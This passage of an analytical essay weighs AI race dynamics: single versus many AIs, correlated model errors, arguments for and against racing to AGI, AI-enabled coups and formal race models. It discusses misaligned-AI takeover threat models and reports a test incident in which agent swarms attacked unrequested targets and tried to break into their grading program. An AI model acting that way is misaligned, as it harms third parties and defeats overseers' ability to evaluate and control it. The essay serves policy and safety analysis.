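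Variety also stops a field from settling on an answer too early. For decades, most researchers believed that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, partly because one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial theory, which turned out to be correct. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that these mechanisms are not specific to humans.

That may well be true, but one company could own the whole team. OpenAI could run thousands of different agents in its own data centres and keep everything they discovered. The team would also need members that get stuck in different places, but current models make many of the same mistakes.

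The ecosystem argument is about companies instead of agents. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the executives of one leading company make nearly all the important decisions until the American government gets involved. The argument holds that a real company would have much less freedom. It would spend its revenue on computing power as fast as it earned it, so it would have to keep going back to investors. It would also need partners to build its data centres and make its chips. Such partners can have a lot of power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft's support helped him to return within days.

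The company would also need revenue, which would slow it down because computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research. In the revenue forecast behind *AI 2027*, OpenAI charges $20,000 a month for an AI researcher and $10,000 for an AI software engineer. If rivals are less than a year behind, competition should push those prices down. AI also costs more to supply than earlier internet products. Netflix can show a film to another subscriber for almost nothing, but each chatbot answer uses computing power. Many customers also need other firms to fit the models into their existing work.

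Raising money looks like less of an obstacle now that investors value both Anthropic and OpenAI at over $1 trillion. But Anthropic's share sale will give it more outside owners to answer to.

The main reply is that an automated research loop inside one company could escape these limits. If AI systems did the research, the company could use its best models internally and worry less about what customers would pay for them. It could also keep its progress secret from investors and suppliers who might otherwise object. It would already have a large stock of chips, and better algorithms would get more out of them. The loop might even run on large groups of existing models, without ever-larger data centres.

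Proponents of the ecosystem argument concede that economic limits weaken once superintelligence exists. The disagreement is therefore about the period before then, and its resolution depends on the speed of self-improvement. A chip supplier or a government has time to intervene if each round takes months, but probably not if each takes days.

Even if the ecosystem argument is correct, it does more to limit what a winner could do than to rule out a winner. Similarly, one studio can own a film even though the film needs financiers, cinemas and hundreds of crew.

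### One dominant AI or many

The blogger Beren calls a singleton run by an AI "AI monotheism", and a future in which many AIs have roughly equal power "AI polytheism". If a single AI takes control, nobody will be able to correct it afterwards, so its developers have to align it on the first attempt. Beren points out that people almost never solve hard problems that way. Alignment researchers in 2015, for example, would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without first seeing it or something like it.

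With many AIs, developers can learn from the first failure before they build the second and third systems. One dangerous AI needn't be fatal either, because the others could contain it, much as the rest of the population usually contains the criminals and sociopaths found in every society.

Beren also explains how such a balance could last. In multiplayer strategy games, the strongest player can often beat any single rival, so the others form an alliance against it. Weaker AIs might likewise ally against the strongest one, unless it grows so fast that it can beat the alliance too.

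A future with many AIs could bring more chances of disaster. Competition could also change AIs that start out well. An AI that puts part of its effort into helping people will grow more slowly than one that puts all of it into growth, so over time the second kind could crowd out the first. Beren leans towards seeing this future as the more likely one but doesn't conclude that it is safer.

### Five systems with a 10% risk each

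The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose there are five AI systems, each with a 10% chance of failing badly. If the failures are independent and any one of them is fatal, the chance of disaster is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If five AI systems each have a 10% chance of failing and always fail together, the risk of a fatal failure is 10%, the same as for a single system. If the failures are independent and only the failure of all five is fatal, the risk is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%.

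Reality is probably somewhere in between. We could model this as a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all five systems fail, with the rest of each system's 10% risk being independent.

| What it takes for a disaster | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared flaw | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one system fails | 41% | 27.5% | 10% |
| At least three fail | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
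| All five fail | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

The middle row is closest to Beren's picture, in which a sound majority restrains a rogue minority. Similarity between the systems lowers the risk in the top row and raises it in the other two. The case for more variety in AI therefore depends on a single failure being survivable. The table also assumes that each system's risk stays at 10%, although more competitors could make every developer less careful.

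Which row applies depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which probably varies by type of harm. Goertzel notes that people can patch a hacked computer but can't take back a released virus. He concedes that an AI a tenth as intelligent as the best one might be enough for a group to design a bioweapon. That puts engineered diseases near the top row. Cyberattacks seem closer to the lower rows, because defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. Beren thinks cyber generally favours defence but suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

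### How alike today's models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence about which column applies. It compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. For a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

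Models with the same base architecture agreed more often, but only by about eight percentage points in the larger set. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. This suggests that models with different designs are less independent than one might hope. But most of those architectures are variants of the transformer, so the comparison provides little evidence about designs as different as LeCun's or Silver's.

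Random choice is also too low a standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two independent students would often choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this with 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of tests. On its scale, 0 is the agreement expected from independent errors, and 1 would mean that whenever either model was wrong, the other gave the same wrong answer.

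The study measured how alike two models were by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. Texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on the scale of shared errors, and the least similar averaged 0.086. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would explain, though they were far from always failing together. Differences in the meaning of the answers hardly mattered, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. The study found a correlation among existing models and did not test whether a team of dissimilar ones would be more reliable.

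The overlap looks greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. A standard formula shows what this means for a group. If $n$ forecasters have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

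$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and five are still worth only about 1.2. The usual correlation among people is 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 five people are worth 2.8. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

None of these studies measured dangerous failures, which could be more or less correlated across models than exam errors are, because picking a wrong answer in a test is different from pursuing a wrong goal. The companies' similar data and training methods are reasons to expect some correlation. Beren adds that AIs might exchange parts of their trained networks, much as bacteria swap genes, which could make them more alike.

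The 0.001% figure is therefore very sensitive to shared flaws. A 1% chance that all five systems share a flaw would raise it to about 1%. Shared errors also make it harder for AI systems to supervise each other. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated weaker models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes.

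Very different designs might fail more independently, but some of them could be more dangerous individually. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from human writing. A system that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, AI agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. If one of the five systems had a 30% chance of failing instead of 10%, and failures were independent, the risk in the top row would rise from 41% to 54%.

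Goertzel's network would spread control among many participants, and he argues that outsiders could inspect its reasoning step by step. But he wants every participant to build on his Hyperon framework, so a flaw in it could reach every machine at once. He also says the network is only partly protected against rogue copies, because a determined state might rebuild enough of it elsewhere.

Beren points out that the same defences that stop a dangerous AI from taking control would also stop a well-aligned one from removing its dangerous rivals. Better security therefore makes a world of many AIs more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

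## The case that one actor must win

People who think one actor must win the race to AGI care about who owns it, and rarely about which design it uses. They mostly have governments in mind. The most serious proponents believe that AI could be catastrophic, so they want a winner for safety as well as power.

### The argument in its advocates' own texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the Gulf War, in which Iraq had the fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress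 into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the country in the lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding the quietest submarines or building thousands of interceptors for every missile.

Aschenbrenner did not think America could take such a lead for granted. China could already make chips with circuitry as fine as that of Nvidia's A100, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He expected China to steal the algorithms it lacked.

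Aschenbrenner's greatest fear about a Chinese victory is that it might never end. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could refuse to obey. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines and find dissenters with near-perfect lie detection. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are and isn't simply assuming that Western ones are better. He wants to keep a world that can discover and correct its mistakes.

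He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". By the time both governments took AI seriously enough to want one, he argues, they would also believe that falling months behind could be permanent, and each would be tempted to break the treaty. He would rather give an alliance of democracies a "healthy lead". A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

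Amodei reached a similar conclusion in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep key equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it.

The American government also aims to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at only six to nine months and said, "So really, every month counts". This argument differs from Aschenbrenner's because, if every month counts, there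 are none to spare for safety.

The combined argument is roughly that somebody will build AGI whatever any one developer does, so if careful developers hold back, careless or hostile ones will build it first. On this view, a hostile winner would be worse than a friendly one, a friendly actor with a large lead could use part of that lead to work on safety, and a race with few competitors is easier to control than one with many.

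### Whether restraint gives the lead away

It is hard to say how soon China would build AGI without the United States, because Chinese companies have so far followed American ones. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Chinese companies benefit from following because they can train on the answers of American models, copy proven methods, read American research and use smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages, instead of six to seven.

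This weakens the claim that each month of restraint gives up a month of the lead. Suppose the slipstream saves China six months. If American companies held their new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' fewer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more. But each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a company that gives up part of its supply loses less ground than one might expect. A sixteen-fold advantage is four doublings, and halving American computing power would give up only one of them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone and stay in first place. That estimate is based on today's methods, though, and a Chinese discovery that didn't depend on American work could make it wrong.

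The claim that restraint gives the lead away holds better between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are at most a few months apart, and neither needs to follow the other to make progress. If one stopped, the other would take its customers and investors. But a rival's win is also least frightening here, because both companies are subject to American law and have made similar promises about safety.

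*Keep the Future Human* argues that companies see themselves as responsible stewards of AI's power, while nations see themselves as guardians against a hostile rival. If every racer believes it is the careful one, the argument that the careful must not hold back gives all of them a reason to race. The argument is also useful to businesses. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had pushed for a larger military role for AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". These motives are a reason to check the evidence for the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

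### How much worse a hostile winner would be

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Advocates could answer with Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which AI overwhelms older sources of strength such as factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard then asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI that powerful.

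Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly. He fears it because of its record, which includes detaining a million Uyghurs and suppressing freedom in Hong Kong. That record is a good reason not to trust it with absolute power, but it doesn't establish how much extra risk of losing control of AI is worth accepting to keep China from winning.

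A small calculation shows how much the answer depends on this judgement. Give a safe victory for one's own side the value 1 and a loss of control the value 0. A rival's victory, with its AI under control, is worth $v$. Suppose that restraint leaves a 50% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance that whoever finishes first loses control. Racing raises the chance of finishing first to 70% but raises the chance of losing control to $c$. Racing is then worthwhile if

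$$(1-c)(0.7 + 0.3v) > 0.9\,(0.5 + 0.5v).$$

| Value of a rival's controlled victory ($v$) | Highest risk of losing control at which racing pays |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 36% |
| 0.2 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.9 (nearly as good as winning) | 12% |

All the inputs are invented, but two people who agree about the technical risk could still disagree about racing because one is more afraid of China. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival speeds up too, the chance of finishing first falls back to 50%, and racing has raised the risk without improving the chance of winning, whatever the value of $v$.

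### "Against racing to AGI"

For most of their argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the advocates' premises that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its controller a decisive strategic advantage, and that national security depends on who gets it. They still conclude that racing is against everyone's interest, including the likely winner's.

They start with the number of separate ways in which things could go wrong. By a catastrophe they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and they list five:

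- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- The people who control an aligned AGI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A state goes to war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption follows another until societies can no longer recover.
- Competition leads people to hand over power to AI systems bit by bit, even though each system does what its owner wants.

Solving alignment would remove only the misaligned takeover. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance (again an invented figure), the total risk would be about 23%, and perfect alignment would reduce it to about 19%.

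The danger of preventive war is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because the more convincing his picture of the winner's power, the more reason a rival has to attack first. A nuclear state that expected to lose its deterrent would have to decide whether to act while it still had one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a crisis could become unstable if a state merely believed an adversary could locate its missiles and submarines. Faster military decisions would also leave leaders less time to call each other.

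They next argue that keeping AGI from malicious users, persuading the loser of a race not to start a war, and preventing the gradual transfer of power to machines all require laws, treaties or changes in institutions. AI can help a little, and there is some evidence that language models improve political deliberation. But a parliament cannot deliberate ten times faster just because models improve ten times faster, and racers have reasons to hide the information the public would need.

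They also argue that racing undermines the safety research its advocates rely on. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Much safety research consists of tests that show when the frontier is about to leave the range, and these tests are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when it fails them.

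Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their case with payoffs for two states. The numbers only show which outcomes a state prefers, not by how much.

| Assumptions | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
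| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The racing view produces a prisoner's dilemma, even when the joint race becomes more dangerous. Racing still earns 4 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Once winning is worth less, racing and restraint are equally good against a restrained rival, but racing remains better against a racing one. According to the paper, racing is no longer dominant at this point, though a state that races still never does worse than if it had held back. Only the benefits of cooperation make restraint the better response to a restrained rival, which turns the game into a trust dilemma.

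So in the paper's tables, the three arguments about the dangers of racing are not enough to produce the result. It also depends on cooperation bringing benefits, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't try to estimate how likely the necessary cooperation is. Someone with stronger doubts about a decisive strategic advantage could reach the same result by reducing the value of racing alone from 3 to 2.

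Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. A state that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint has become impossible. In 2025 they thought no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Most Chinese companies still publish their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a secret race for domination, although American officials now talk as if a race is under way.

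The reaction to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown suggests that a rival can easily see even caution as hostile. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down while the United States kept China behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. A state newspaper may well have objected to any American plan, but if China believes this one was meant to hold it back, it has less reason to slow down itself.

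### Tegmark's objection

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked Amodei's coalition soon after Amodei proposed it. He thinks the contest is a suicide race, not an arms race. The winner of an arms race at least has the weapons, but he thinks the winner of a race to AGI would be unable to control what it had built and would lose along with everyone else.

Regulators require quantitative limits on the risk from airliners and nuclear reactors, and Tegmark wants the same for AGI. Nobody has an accepted way to calculate such a limit for a system that is smarter than its makers and may be looking for gaps in its safeguards. Tegmark argues that even someone who fears permanent dictatorship much more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He proposes that America and China both build powerful but controllable AI tools, while their nuclear deterrents keep either from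 trying to conquer the other.

In terms of the payoff table, Tegmark ranks "both race" below "only your rival races". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but set it aside. If this ranking is right, a state should hold back even when its rival doesn't. But that follows only if a rival racing alone is less likely to lose control than two states racing each other. If AGI escapes from whoever builds it, one state's restraint achieves nothing unless the other state also stops. Tegmark would add that the other state has just as much reason to stop.

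Defenders of racing can reply that they think control is more likely to succeed. The chance of permanent authoritarian rule is

$$P(\text{authoritarian rule}) = P(\text{control}) \times P(\text{authoritarian rule} \mid \text{control}).$$

If both sides assume a 50% chance that a winner who keeps control of AGI becomes a dictator, they can still worry about different things. Someone who puts the chance of keeping control at 90% sees a 45% risk of dictatorship and a 10% risk of losing control, and will worry mostly about who wins. Someone who puts it at 30% sees risks of 15% and 70%, and will worry mostly about losing control, even if the two agree entirely about China.

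Tegmark's alternative has its own weakness, because a tool that can write excellent software could help someone build the AGI that the rules forbid. He accepts that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants, so his plan also needs strong enforcement in both countries.

He also makes a good point about companies that might claim to be keeping a plan for controlling AGI secret from competitors. A company with such a plan would have a strong reason to publish it, because if it lost the race, it would much rather that the winner controlled its AGI than that nobody did. It might object that the plan would also reveal how to build more capable systems, but it could still publish the parts that wouldn't.

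### What a lead would have to buy

The safety argument for winning holds only if the leader uses some of its lead for the pause, the alignment work and the international safety regime that Aschenbrenner wants. A leader that used all of it to get further ahead would gain power without the promised safety.

China is now six to seven months behind, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of the American lead if China kept advancing at full speed. Amodei hopes for a longer delay, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates the lead over China at six to twelve months. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as accepting that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. The delay he wants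 doesn't fit within the lead he thinks America has, unless that lead grows, China also slows, or China depends on following America as much as ChinaTalk believes.

Amodei wants to make the lead "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Without one, a government can always put off using its lead until the lead is larger. American AI has stayed months ahead in various evaluations over the past year, yet people keep saying China is about to catch up.

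The United States may be half a year ahead of China, but no American company is half a year ahead of the others. If one company paused alone for six months, its American competitors would overtake it long before a Chinese company caught up. The companies could use the national lead only by slowing down together, either by agreement or because the government made them. So even the plan for one country to win depends on some cooperation among its companies.

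The record of past leaders is mixed at best. During the year GPT-4 led the field, OpenAI promised its alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured. It later disbanded the team, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it broke the promise. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Whatever it gave up, Anthropic was still at or near the front in late 2026.

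Aschenbrenner relies on a better-known precedent. The United States led in nuclear weapons and offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for a non-proliferation regime, backed by American military power. But the United States secured no such agreement while it alone had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, nearly two decades after the first Soviet test, and the Soviet Union was one of its sponsors. The precedent shows that a powerful state can help stop a technology from spreading, but not that it can do so without its main rival.

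Those who favour winning can still argue that every alternative is worse. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that an agreement to slow down would slow only the United States, because satellites can't detect AI progress as they can gas emissions and inspectors couldn't check every company in a country of China's size. It likens such an agreement to the Paris climate agreement, under which Washington promised early cuts while China let its emissions rise until about 2030. The essay is an opinion piece and treats verification as impossible without examining any method for it. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly criticises *Situational Awareness* for being too pessimistic about international collaboration and passing over a pause too quickly.

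### Fewer racers and more concentrated power

*The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the American national security state will become involved in building superintelligence within a few years. A single national project would settle whose lead it is, because no domestic competitor could overtake it during a pause. It might also be more secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models.

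Having fewer racers means fewer chances for someone to be careless, but it also leaves fewer people able to stop the winner. Aschenbrenner's warning about dictators applies to elected leaders too, because an army of obedient robots would free a president from dependence on soldiers just as it would free Xi Jinping. He acknowledges that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it, and he hopes that America's constitutional tradition will hold. But the constitution relies partly on officials who can refuse an order, and those officials are among the people the machines would replace.

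*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, someone could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Exclusive access becomes more likely if a secret project has a large lead or a company keeps its best model for internal use. The danger can therefore come from the friendly winner, and it grows with the lead that the safety argument calls for.

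*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports strong security for a national project but calls for a system like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked. It also calls for a way to eventually share the benefits with ordinary Americans. Checks on the use of the technology can slow the project, because an official with the power to refuse an order can also delay one, and a government that believes every month counts may not want that.

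Amodei has the same worry about companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his January 2026 essay put AI companies among the risks, directly after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and the best models and have daily contact with millions of people. He also worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder. An agreement can concentrate power too, as a victory can. Amodei later proposed that leading companies coordinate their pace, with government help over antitrust law. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be writing the rules for everyone. Cohere is outside that handful, but the objection doesn't depend on that.

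### How Amodei's position changed

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly. Anthropic was still making a similar argument in a paper published by mid-May 2026. It wrote that democracies must lead in AI, that they already had a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task was not to squander it. Four months later, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

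Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly, he says, because recursive self-improvement is starting to happen. If nobody checks this process, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents chose targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

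Amodei doesn't think he was wrong to reject a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of future danger would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do show the relevant failures, and extra time would let researchers learn from them. This is a more careful version of the racers' argument that alignment research needs capable systems. It supports speed only until systems are capable enough to study, and he now thinks they are.

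In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning when he asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown can protect whoever is in front. Karpf mostly grants that the concern may be genuine, but thinks the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, also backed the call, which complicates the accusation of self-interest. He said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Times of Israel.

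Amodei's position on China has changed much less. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, prevent the theft of models and ensure that no slowdown lets China take the lead. He once wanted a lead in order to spread democracy, and now he also needs it to provide time for safety. Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough to weaken Amodei's objection that a pause would let authoritarian states get there first. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Zvi suspects the answer is no, because Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and neither reason has to do with China.

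## How competition lowers safety in simple race models

People who disagree about racing mostly agree that competition makes developers less careful. The reason isn't obvious, because a catastrophe would hurt the careless developer too. Formal models show how developers can cut precautions even when they understand the danger, and which conditions lead them to cut more.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

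In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model $n$ teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

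Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the others. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, and a team with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. (In the earlier calculation about a hostile winner, $v$ was the value of a rival's controlled victory, so $e = 1 - v$.)

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by going below $s - D$. Winning that way is worth almost $s - D$ to the runner-up, while losing is worth $(1-e)s$. Overtaking therefore pays if

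$$s - D > (1-e)s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it chooses

$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{e}\right).$$

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) confirms it as a special case of its own model and also gives the runner-up's safety level, which is $(1-e)$ times the leader's. When $D$ is less than $e$, this makes the two teams' scores equal, so the leader would lose the race if it became any more careful.

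With a lead of $D = 0.2$ and $e = 0.5$, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, and winning would then be worth no more than the 0.2 it gets from losing. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the runner-up could have won with a safety level just under 0.4, and winning would have been worth more than the 0.3 it would get from losing. If $e$ rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

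The leader wins in both cases and would also win if both teams took every precaution. With $e = 0.5$, taking every precaution would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. With $e = 1$, the runner-up gets 0 either way, so it would gain nothing from an agreement that leaves it in second place.

### Teams, enmity and skill

Since capabilities are random, the average danger depends on how far apart the top two teams tend to be. With $n$ teams, the average lead is $\mu/(n+1)$. As long as $\mu$ is no greater than $e$, the leader never reaches full safety except at the very limit, and the average risk is

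$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)},$$

which matches the paper. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More teams means a closer contest at the top, and the leader has less room for precautions.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that developers would also lower effective enmity by promising to give away part of any enormous profits.

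The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution improves a team's score by 1, which hardly matters if capabilities range from 0 to 100 but decides the race if they range from 0 to 0.1. A higher $\mu$ makes the race safer in every version of the model. As $\mu$ approaches 0, the teams stop taking any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines $\mu$, though people could direct research towards approaches where skipping precautions brings little advantage.

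Enmity between today's leading companies may be well below 1, since investors expect several of them to earn enormous sums. But their leads are small, and with $e = 0.2$ and $D = 0.02$, the winner's safety is only 0.1. The formula is more useful for showing what pushes safety up or down than for predicting its level. It implies that two level rivals would take no precautions at all, but real companies do take some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence on how effective those will be in the long term.

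### The danger of knowing more

The paper's surprising result is that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues solve three cases, in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or not even their own. They consider the last case fairly realistic for AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

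A team that knows nothing has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this is above 1. The paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

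| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, $\mu = 2$, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $\mu = 0.5$, $e = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If capability matters a lot ($\mu$ is large), a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is unlikely. When every capability is public, two strong teams that are closely matched will both cut their precautions. Once $\mu$ is large, doubling it cuts the risk in a two-team race to a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to about half if they are public.

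The bottom row is an exception that the paper's abstract doesn't mention. When skill and enmity are both low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, although complete ignorance is still the safest. Another exception is that more teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

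Today's AI companies fall somewhere between the private and public cases, because public test scores let everyone compare released models but not unreleased ones. The result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities. It isn't an argument against letting rivals check each other's precautions, because the teams in this model choose theirs without seeing what the others have chosen.

### Adding luck

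In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by $d$, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-md)},$$

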